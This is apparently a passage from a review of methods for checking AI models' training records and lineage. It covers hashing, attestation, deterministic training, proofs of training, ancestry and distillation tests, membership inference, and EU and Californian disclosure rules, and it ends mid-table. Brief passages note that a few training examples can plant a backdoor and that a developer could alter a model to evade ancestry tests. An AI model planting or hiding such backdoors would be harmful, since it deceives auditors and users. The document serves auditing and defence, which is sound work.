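
To combine a left fingerprint *a* with a right fingerprint *b*, calculate 3*a* + 5*b* + 7 and keep the last two digits. (A real tree would use SHA-256 again, since anyone could cheat this rule.)

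*First pair: 3 × 12 + 5 × 45 + 7 = 268, so 68*

*Second pair: 3 × 31 + 5 × 82 + 7 = 510, so 10*

*Root: 3 × 68 + 5 × 10 + 7 = 261, so 61*

The developer publishes the root, 61, before training starts. If someone later edits the filtering code, its fingerprint becomes 57, the second pair gives 88, and the root becomes 51, which doesn't match the published 61.

The tree also lets the developer reveal one file at a time. To show that the filtering code belongs to the published record, the developer hands over the code and the fingerprints 82 and 68. An auditor calculates 31 from the code, then 10, then 61, without seeing the other three files. With a million files, the developer would need to hand over only about 20 fingerprints along with the revealed file.

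A fingerprint can reveal changes only in the data it was computed from. A fingerprint of LAION-5B's list of web addresses would stay the same if an image at one of those addresses changed. Fingerprints of the images would reveal the change, though they couldn't bring back a deleted image. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a Merkle tree of document IDs and a chain of fingerprints for the model's weights during training. If the IDs are only labels, someone could replace a document's text without changing the tree's root fingerprint.

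Even a perfect tree shows only that the files haven't changed since the developer published the root. The developer could have written false records from the start, or also trained on files that aren't in the tree. The proposal's ledger also isn't designed to prove that each training step was correct.

### Who vouches for a step

An attestation is a signed statement that someone carried out a given step on given inputs. B's developer could sign a statement that fine-tuning A on the answers produced B, including the fingerprints of all three. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the media-standards group C2PA, describes credentials that would let someone who receives an AI system's output check the records of the model behind it.

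Software companies already use the attestation systems in-toto and SLSA. These work best when a build always gives the same result, because an outsider can repeat the build and compare fingerprints. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the systems are poorly suited to model training. An attacker who takes over a training cluster can produce a sabotaged model with valid signatures, and an outsider who reran the training would normally get a different model even without sabotage.

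Cesarano and Monperrus also write that in-toto and SLSA represent steps with a single parent. A merged model has several parents, and a distilled model depends on a teacher that may belong to another company. B's developer can sign for the answers it received from C, but only C's developer can vouch for C's training on D2. They suggest using fingerprints for every step that gives a repeatable result, such as preparing data or storing weights at lower precision, and relying on attestation only for the training.

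Special hardware can do the signing instead of the developer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's chips produce a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, with a signature that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. Those outsiders have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security, but not the developer's account of which program ran.

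Large training runs are still a problem. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) calls full-scale training inside the more common protected processors "often impractical". *Atlas* (2025), a system for hardware-backed records, leaves training across several machines and combinations of models to future work. *PAL*M* (2026) covers processors and graphics chips, and tracks operations on datasets as well as training. None of these systems can determine whether a text file entering the protected machine came from a person or from another company's model.

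### Rerunning the training

The most direct way to check a training record is to repeat the training, but the new weights usually differ slightly from the originals. This is because chips vary the order of their calculations, and the order affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition rounds back to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

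Developers can now avoid variation between repeated training runs if they accept slower training, although Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible. According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly use deterministic training, which gives identical results when they repeat a run on the same system. Making one common attention program deterministic can reduce its speed by up to 37.9%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic.

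This helps the developer more than an outsider, who probably has different machines. Donaghy and colleagues therefore wrote software that gives exactly the same result on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. It always adds numbers in the same order, and it calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. Machines differ in how they treat extremely small numbers, so the software sets these to zero on all of them, as the least capable machine does.

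They used this software to train Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, on 48 chips in about four weeks. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fingerprint for each of the 80,957 steps. An auditor can replay a step on a single machine, which does the work of the 48 chips one after another, and compare the result's fingerprint with the published one. Repeating the whole run this way would take far too long, so they want many volunteers to check different steps.

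The chance of detecting undisclosed data depends on the number of volunteers. If a developer used such data in 1% of the steps, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those steps. If the developer used it in only one step, the same 300 checks would miss it more than 99% of the time. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), so the volunteers would need to check nearly every step.

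Open-1B's record also starts after most of the data filtering, because its developers took the data from four public collections and mostly relied on filtering others had done. One of those collections, FineWeb-Edu, was built using a classifier to pick educational pages. A volunteer could confirm every step of Open-1B's training without learning what had shaped that classifier, which is another case of the missing-link problem.

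### Proofs of training

Other methods try to avoid repeating everything. In proof-of-learning, which researchers developed in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model, the developer hands over a transcript containing the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor reruns a few stretches between checkpoints and calculates

*error = distance between rerun and reported weights / average distance the weights moved*

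If the weights moved about 10 units and the rerun ends 0.2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is 0.2/10, or 0.02. The auditor accepts small errors because rounding can make the rerun differ slightly from the original. This approach is only meant to stop cheats who use less computation than the original training did. Later researchers found ways around the first version.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, aim to catch a developer who is willing to spend more. In their scheme, proof of training data, the developer calculates the random seed from fingerprints of all the data:

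*seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)*

*H* is a hash function, *d₁* to *dₙ* are the documents, and *r* is a number the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document completely changes the order, so the developer can't easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

The auditor then checks whether the model remembers the right documents at the right time:

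*memorisation of d = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d*

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If it averages 3.2 on unseen documents and is 3.0 on a training document *d*, the memorisation of *d* is 0.2. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation tends to peak at the checkpoint just after the model trained on *d* and then fades. Fake checkpoints made by blending two others did not show this pattern. The test also detected when a developer had skipped documents it claimed to have used.

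This check can't reveal undisclosed training documents, because the auditor doesn't have them. Large additions cause an unusual jump in the model's weights, and the auditor can confirm them by rerunning that part of the training. Small additions can go unnoticed, so Choi and colleagues warn that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, because the data doesn't exist before training starts.

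A zero-knowledge proof would let the auditor check the training without seeing the data or the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to each, which works like a fingerprint, and then proves that training on the committed data gave the committed weights. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extends this to a common kind of fine-tuning for language models.

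These methods differ greatly in scale and in the computing resources they need. The figures for Kaizen, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes its own method. The figures for *zkDL* (2023) come from its developers.

| Method | Largest model shown | Cost | What a dishonest developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying steps (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion parameters | Training about 5 times slower than with standard software | The origin of the published data, and changes in steps nobody replays |
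| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million in their own training runs, 1 billion in tests on existing checkpoints | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any reruns | Small amounts of extra data |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 seconds of proving per step | The origin of the committed data |
| *zkDL* | 10 million | Under 1 second of proving per step | The origin of the committed data |
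| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds of proving per test, plus the commitment | All of the training data |

At Kaizen's speed, proving as many training steps as Open-1B took would require more than two years, even though Kaizen's network is less than 1% of Open-1B's size. zkDL is much faster, but the two aren't directly comparable because zkDL uses a different type of network and proof.

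The last row looks impressive because zkLLMPoT proves something easier. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. This stops the developer from swapping in another model or preparing for the test. But the proof contains no evidence about how the model was made, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee of provenance. They estimated the 131 seconds by adding up measurements of separate operations on artificial inputs.

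### How far practice has come

The Allen Institute's OLMo models are among the best documented. Ojewale and colleagues credit OLMo's developers with describing the training documents, filtering and settings in considerable detail. Outsiders can compare these descriptions with the released data. But Donaghy and colleagues point out that retraining OLMo, or other open models such as Apertus, Marin and Pythia, from the published recipe gives slightly different weights, so retraining can't prove that the released weights came from that data. Open records still make partial checks possible. Choi and colleagues could test their method on Pythia because its developers had published the exact order of the training data.

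Definitions of openness require less than an auditor would need. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition, as Hatta describes it, requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework reserves its top class for models released with their raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Neither standard guarantees that someone who retrains a model from what was released will get the same weights.

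Few companies appear to have tested the more ambitious tools in daily use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor and audit AI systems. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic conditions.

### The case for secrecy

Developers also have reasons not to publish good records. Cesarano and Monperrus mention trade secrets, licences that forbid disclosure, and the risk that disclosure will lead to legal claims against the developer. Privacy is another reason, since a dataset may contain medical records or private messages.

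Privacy is a strong reason not to publish the documents themselves, but a weak reason not to name their source or let an auditor inspect them. Trade secrets justify more secrecy, because a competitor could benefit from knowing the data mixture or the filtering rules alone. Fear of legal claims is the least convincing reason from the public's point of view, since the people with claims are among those who most need the records. But it helps explain why voluntary records contain so little detail, because developers who disclose their data honestly take a legal risk that they could avoid by saying nothing, as some competitors do.

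Showing the records only to an auditor would address most of these concerns. Choi and colleagues suggest running their checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would give the auditor fingerprints, and the full data and weights would never leave the cluster. Cryptography could further reduce the need for trust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and later answers an auditor's questions without revealing either. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such a proof reveals the training procedure.

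If developers disclose their records only to an auditor, however, people who build on the model can't trace its lineage any further, and outsiders can't look, as Thiel's team did with LAION-5B, for problems the auditor didn't think of. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the names of all parent models and data sources and a Merkle root, and to show the contents only to the auditor. A court could later demand a single file and check that it was part of the original record.

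Even with fingerprinted and signed records, an auditor would depend on the developer to name every source. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a model was not trained on a particular dataset as an unsolved problem. If a developer passes off another model's answers as its own text, every fingerprint and signature can still be valid, so an investigator would have to look for traces of the other model in the finished one.

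## Inferring ancestry and training data from a finished model

A finished model can contain evidence of its past even when its developer kept no records or falsified them. Investigators use this evidence to determine which earlier models the model descends from, whether a particular item was in its training data, and whether that item contributed to a particular output. The tests for ancestry are much stronger than the tests for the other two.

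A model's ancestry, its training data and the effect of that data on a particular output have to be established separately. In the graph of models A to F, F is the average of B and E, which both started as copies of A. B also learned from C's answers, and C's training data, D2, contained old loan decisions. A regulator might establish that F descends from A without learning whether a given loan decision was in D2. Even if the decision was in D2, it may not have affected the score of the applicant who complained.

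### Traces of the training order

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the order of a model's training data to test whether another model descends from it. Developers normally shuffle this data at random, and a language model memorizes examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Its fine-tuned descendants inherit this pattern. The original developer takes a sample of its training examples, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether later examples tend to have higher probabilities.

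If someone trained the suspect model independently, its probabilities can't depend on another developer's shuffle, even if both developers used the same documents. Suppose the developer checks five examples:

| Position in the original training order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under the suspect model | −3.4 | −3.3 | −3.1 | −3.0 | −2.8 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means that the model assigns the text a higher probability, so the two rankings match exactly. Five examples can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, all equally likely after a random shuffle. An independent model has a 1 in 120 chance, or about 0.8%, of matching exactly. This is the p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models are independent. If two neighbouring examples had swapped places, 5 of the 120 orders would match at least as well, and the p-value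 would be about 4%.

For larger samples, the researchers use Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the difference between an example's two ranks. Swapping two neighbours among the five examples lowers *ρ* from 1 to 0.9. The real correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it possible to detect such small correlations. With a million examples, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance less than once in 10²² times. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, so the researchers subtracted the log-likelihood under an unrelated model, which reduced the number of queries they needed about tenfold.

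They tested 29 public models fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, two families whose developers published the training order. According to the paper's appendix, they sampled 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for each Pythia descendant and at least a million for each OLMo descendant. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of the 29 Pythia descendants and below 10⁻⁴ for every OLMo descendant. The four exceptions were all among the smallest models, and three had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Further training weakened the signal but did not remove it. After one OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, the order of its first pass through the data still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

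The test also exposed an apparent error in Pythia's documentation. According to one model's page, its developers trained it on a version of the data without duplicates. The model's probabilities showed no relation to the order of the data in that version (p = 0.91) but correlated with the order in the version with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

An investigator needs only the probabilities the suspect model assigns to text, not its weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that testing a model through a commercial service would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for a cheap OpenAI model. If the service returns only text, the investigator can estimate the probabilities by checking whether the model continues a training example correctly. If the investigator has only text that someone else collected, such as social media posts, the test requires either hundreds of thousands of tokens or expensive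 retraining of the original model.

The original developer needs a truthful record of its training order. A dishonest developer could sort its examples by the probabilities the suspect model assigns to them, then claim to have trained on them in that order. Publishing a fingerprint of the order before the dispute would prevent this.

### Testing for several ancestors

Most developers have never published their training order, so other tests compare models' behavior. But models trained independently on similar data can behave alike. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two separately trained Pythia models agreed more closely with each other (0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1) than one of them did with its fine-tuned descendant (0.77). An existing test based on this measure would have classified the two separate models as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

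Checking a suspect against many candidates makes false matches more likely. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false match and the errors are independent, 50 comparisons have a 92% chance of producing at least one. Choosing only the closest candidate avoids this, but it would miss one of F's two parents. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore examine all the candidates together and return a set of likely ancestors, which may be empty:

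1. Give the suspect and every candidate the same prompts, and measure how much their answers differ.
2. Find the closest candidate. Shuffle the measured differences among the candidates many times to see how often chance alone would produce one that close.
3. If chance is an unlikely explanation, move that candidate into the set and repeat the test on the rest.
4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

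With enough prompts, the method is meant to guarantee that

*Pr(the set contains every true ancestor among the candidates) ≥ 1 − α*

where *α* is an error rate the investigator chooses, such as 0.05. When 2 of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average, so it rarely included an unrelated model.

The proof assumes that the true ancestors are the candidates closest to the suspect, but the Pythia example shows that this isn't always true. The guarantee also doesn't cover models left out of the candidate set. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on chains of fine-tuned models with up to 3 billion parameters, where a suspect's ancestors were its parent and grandparent. They didn't test merged models separately. Similarity fell with each generation, but grandparents could usually still be told apart from unrelated models.

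### Matching mistakes

Teachers sometimes detect copying because two students make the same unusual mistakes. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, apply this idea to models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They divide the questions into "decision regions", each containing all the questions to which a model gives the same answer, and test whether a suspect model has inherited the original's regions. They present 3,000 questions with the answer options in several orders and select 40 on which the original picks the same wrong answer more than half the time, preferring wrong answers that the original chooses by a wide margin and that an unrelated model rarely gives.

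In one example, a descendant matched the original model's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched on 10, about what guessing among four options would produce. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs with the threshold set to flag 1% of the unrelated ones. The related pairs included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models, but the researchers don't report a separate detection rate for each type.

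A 1% false-positive rate is less reassuring when few of the suspect models descend from the original. If 10 of 1,000 models do, the test would find about 9 of them and falsely flag about 10 others, so roughly half of the flagged models would be false positives. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the only basis for an accusation. They also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test, but a developer who knew the source of the questions could try.

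The same method's error rates can differ greatly between studies. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) optimise prompts that make a base model slightly prefer one word to another, then check whether a suspect model has the same preferences. On about 700 fine-tuned or compressed models, they report high detection rates and almost no false positives, and most of the models they missed had lost much of their general ability. Zhang and colleagues found that the same method detected only 7.1% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, but they ran a version that used fewer resources and often queried the original and the suspect in different prompt formats. Using the same format for all the models raised another test's detection rate from 19.4% to 81.6%.

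### Detecting merging and distillation

Merging dilutes a model's distinctive features. *FPEdit* (2025) tests this with a fingerprint that a developer plants in a model before release, and reports that the fingerprint survived in 99–100% of cases when the marked model made up at least 80% of the merged one, but in only 58% when its share fell to 70%.

An investigator who has the weights can do better, because a merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents. Suppose two of the weights in the graph are as follows:

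| | A | B | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Second weight | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

If F contains a share *b* of the changes that turned A into B, and a share *e* of those that turned A into E, then

*0.4b − 0.2e = 0.1*

*0.1b + 0.5e = 0.3*

The only solution is *b* = *e* = 0.5, so F is an equal mixture of B and E. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) does the same with hundreds of thousands of sampled weights, looking for the proportions that fit best. For one public merge, its estimates were within 0.011 of the proportions the developer had published. The tool also identified the right parent in all 13 cases, with no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, so the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%.

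A score also needs a baseline. Bin Adil and Aamir report that an anonymous group accused Huawei in July 2025 of deriving its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights, compared with roughly 0.3–0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied the accusation, the published analysis disappeared, and no neutral party could repeat it.

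None of these weight comparisons can find C, because B contains none of C's weights. Behavioural tests have a similar problem. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports similarities of at least 0.9873 between distilled students and their base models. This is good evidence of where a student's weights came from, but it doesn't identify the teacher. Zhang and colleagues also count a student as related to its base model, not to its teacher.

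Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found a way to identify the teacher by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

*score = earlier version's loss on the candidate's text − student's loss on the same text*

Suppose A's loss on C's answers is 1.6 and B's is 1.2, which gives C a score of 0.4. On answers from another model, G, A's loss is 1.0 and B's is 0.9, which gives G a score of 0.1. B's loss is lower on G's answers than on C's, but so is A's. Fine-tuning lowered the loss more on C's answers, which points to C as the teacher.

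The researchers distilled 24 students themselves and kept the 19 that performed better than their base models. The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19, while using only the student's own loss identified it for 2. The experiments covered students with a single teacher in the last stage of training, but many real models have learned from several others at different stages. An investigator also needs a suitable earlier version of the student.

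A developer can make its model easier to recognise as a teacher by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text the model writes. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), students of two watermarked teachers picked up the pattern, and the detector flagged 79.2% and 81.1% of their texts, compared with at most 1.4% of texts by students of unmarked teachers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that such safeguards can't help with text that others collected before the developer added them.

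### Was this item in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data. The simplest version looks for an unusually low loss, because models tend to predict text they have seen better than text they haven't. But a nursery rhyme or a standard contract is easy for any model to predict. Stronger tests therefore train many reference models, some with the item and some without, and calculate

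*ratio = probability of the suspect's loss if the item was included / probability of that loss if it was not*

A ratio of 1 is not evidence for either answer. Suppose the loss on a document averages 2.95 in models trained on it and 3.00 in models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If the losses follow a bell curve, the AUC is about 0.64, somewhat better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But if the investigator sets the threshold to flag only 1% of documents that were not in the data, the test catches only about 3% of those that were. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) treats the detection rate at a low false-positive rate as critical where false accusations do serious harm.

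*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind, for which the researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. On models that had seen each text once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on the model's size. It reached 0.797 for a model that had seen the same data ten times. Of the 1,000 texts with the strongest evidence of membership in one model's training data, 287 had not been in it, compared with about 500 if the texts had been picked at random.

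The signal is weak because a large language model typically sees most texts only once or a few times, among many millions of others, and later training partly erases what it learned from each. Hayes and colleagues found that training on the same texts in a different order could reverse the test's result for many of them. They could also train reference models on data from the same collection, which outsiders usually can't do for a commercial model. Tests that use less computation are therefore likely to do worse. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of around 0.8, but they compared training texts with texts written after the model's cut-off date, so a test could succeed by detecting which texts were newer.

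The ancestry test of Kuditipudi and colleagues relies on the same weak memorization of individual texts, but combines the evidence from up to millions of them. This approach can also help show that a developer used a whole dataset. If the bank behind D2 had held back a random sample of its decisions, the regulator could check whether C predicted the decisions in D2 better than those held back. The result would be evidence about D2 as a whole, even if the regulator could not tell whether any single decision had been used.

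Training data is easier to detect in some models than in others. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports detecting 15–40% of training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on the type of text, and 4–18% at 0.1%. Its test uses information specific to diffusion models, which generate text by repeatedly filling in or revising many tokens at once. The results don't carry over to the more common models that predict one token at a time.

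### Did this item contribute to the output?

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training items contributed to an output. The direct way to find out is to remove an item, train the model again and compare the outputs, but nobody can afford to do this for every document behind a large model. An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates the result without retraining:

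*change in f(x) if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

Here *f(x)* is the model's output for input *x*, *z* is the training item and *n* is the number of training items. The remaining terms describe how the item is connected to the output through the weights:

- *∇L(z)* lists how much the loss on *z* would change per unit of change in each weight. It shows which way *z* pulled the weights during training.
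- *H* is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, *H⁻¹*, converts the pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move without it.
- *∇f(x)* lists how much the output would change per unit of change in each weight.

For example, a model might have a single weight, *θ*, and give every applicant the average score of 100 past applicants. The average is 5, and one past applicant scored 9. If the loss on a past score *z* is ½(*θ* − *z*)², then *∇L(z)* is 5 − 9 = −4, while *H* and *∇f(x)* are both 1. The formula predicts that removing the score of 9 would change the output by −4/100 = −0.04. Recalculating the average from the other 99 scores gives a change of −0.0404.

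A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, too many for any computer to store or invert. Researchers therefore approximate it, for example by ignoring most of the interactions between layers. They also often search only some of the documents, because they must compute a separate gradient, *∇L(z)*, for each one. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing an item would move the weights only slightly. Developers usually stop training large language models before they reach that minimum. Influence scores are therefore best treated as hypotheses about which documents mattered. Researchers can test them by removing a whole group of high-scoring documents and retraining, preferably with a smaller model.

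Influence functions also only estimate the effects of examples in a model's own training file. For B, they could estimate the effect of one of C's answers, but not the effect of the old loan decisions that shaped C. Tracing the influence back to D2 would require a second calculation on C, and therefore access to C and its data.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that also appear word for word in an output, and shows the user the documents that contain them. This is possible because the data are public. Membership inference is unnecessary for text the tool finds, because anyone can open the document and read the passage.

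A verbatim match doesn't show that the document caused the output. If a model writes "your debts are too high for your income", the phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been missing. A document can also influence an output that shares no words with it, as subliminal learning shows. A credit score is a single number, so searching D2 for it wouldn't reveal whether prejudiced decisions there had lowered it.

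### What a match or its absence proves

A positive ancestry test can be very strong evidence. When an honest record of the training order gives a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, chance is not a serious explanation. The result still doesn't prove misconduct, because the original's licence may allow others to build on it. Tests based on similarity can also mislead an investigator who doesn't know about a shared ancestor. B and E resemble each other because both come from A, but an investigator unaware of A might wrongly conclude that one was copied from the other.

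Evidence that a model was trained on a particular document is usually weaker, unless the document appears in the published training data or the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from it. Retraining the model without the data is still the best test of what that data contributed.

Negative results rarely show that a developer didn't use a model or dataset. One of the Pythia descendants that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested, a model fine-tuned for finance, had a p-value of 0.64. Llama 3, which doesn't descend from Pythia, had a p-value of 0.23 in the same test. Treating high p-values as proof that models are unrelated would have cleared the real descendant more confidently than Llama 3. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless propose using a high p-value from their method as a "Non-Infringement Score". A high p-value can support the narrower claim that the test found no link to any of the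 listed candidates, but that claim is worth little unless the test reliably detects known descendants that have been through similar training.

If F's developer denied using A, the regulator would therefore have a good chance of proving otherwise. If the developer denied that the old loan decisions in D2 had influenced F, failing to find traces of them would prove little, because C might be missing from the list of candidates, or averaging B with E might have weakened the signal too much to detect. To support the denial, the developer would have to produce records of where B's training data came from.

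## Disclosure duties and what auditors are allowed to see

If F's developer has to support its denial with records, someone needs a legal right to see them. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and California has had a similar law since January 2026. EU officials can also demand documents and access that the public does not get.

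### The EU's public summary

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, that can do many different tasks. These rules don't apply to a small network that only scores loans, but they do apply to a language model that a lender might build on. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives four duties for the provider, the company that puts such a model on the EU market:

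- keep technical documentation of the model and its training, for authorities that ask for it
- inform companies that want to build the model into their own systems
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content

Providers who release a model's weights, architecture and usage information under an open licence don't have to keep the documentation or inform other companies, unless the model poses a "systemic risk" (such as large-scale harm to public health or safety). They still have to publish the summary.

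The summary must follow a form that the Commission issued in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), it covers all stages of training, but asks for much more detail about some sources than others:

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
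| Data licensed from rights holders | That it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it collected itself | The crawler, the dates, the type of content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Its users' data | Whether it used any, and which of its services the data came from |
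| Text or images written by other AI models | The models' names if they are on the market, otherwise a description |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public-dataset material of the same type, such as text. Providers don't have to state on the form how much of each source went into the model. They report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 are both in the top box.

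A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified model, under conditions set out in separate guidelines. It then names the original model and describes only the data it used for the modification. Readers have to consult the original model's summary for the rest of the data.

### Following the links back to D2

Suppose models A to F are all general-purpose models on the EU market. F's summary would probably have to name B and E, although the form mentions fine-tuning but not merging. B's summary would name A as the model it modified and C as the model that generated its training answers. This improves on pages that list only inherited weights, which omit C.

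The disclosed lineage can still stop one step before D2. If C's developer licensed the old loan decisions from the bank, the developer has to disclose only that it has licensed some text.

C can also go unnamed. If B's developer downloaded C's answers as a public dataset, it reports them under public datasets and must name the dataset only if it is large. The form also excludes AI models that clean or enrich data, so a developer would probably not have to mention a model that only helped to select documents, as Llama 3 did by rating them for FineMath. Some models that are named may not have a published form yet, because providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one.

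The documentation for authorities must cover more. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, it includes the provenance of the data, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it, and the reasons for key design choices. C's developer would have to be able to tell officials about the bank. But under the open-source exemption, if C poses no systemic risk, its developer could release the weights under an open licence and would then have no duty under Article 53 to document D2 for anyone.

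### California's twelve items

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI that the public can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It covers systems released since January 2022, including existing ones that a developer has materially changed by fine-tuning. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists what the summary must contain:

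1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
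9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

On paper, the Californian law and the EU form reveal different parts of the graph:

| Part of the graph | EU public summary | EU documentation for authorities | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and E as F's parents | Names | Not explicitly required | Not required |
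| C as the writer of B's training answers | C's name, if B's developer had the answers generated | Provenance of the answers | Only that B's developer used synthetic data |
| D2, licensed from a bank | Only that C's developer licensed some text | Provenance, and how the developer obtained it | Source or owner |
| How C's developer filtered D2 | Only steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Methods of cleaning and selection | Whether the developer processed the data, and why |

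A regulator could in principle use the EU summaries to get from F to C, then find the bank on C's Californian page.

In practice, the Californian pages are too vague for this. Goodwin reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified a single dataset. Both listed broad categories, such as publicly available information, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data. Anthropic said it collects web pages with a general-purpose crawler, while OpenAI didn't explain how it collects public data. Crowell's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level", so it is hard to call this a violation. The law also sets no specific penalty, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*.

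### Who has filled in the EU form

In January 2026, five months after the EU duty began, researchers searched for published summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, report that they found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They then scored the five documents on up to 242 points, covering how clear and complete the information was ("transparency") and how easily people could find and understand it ("usefulness"):

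| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
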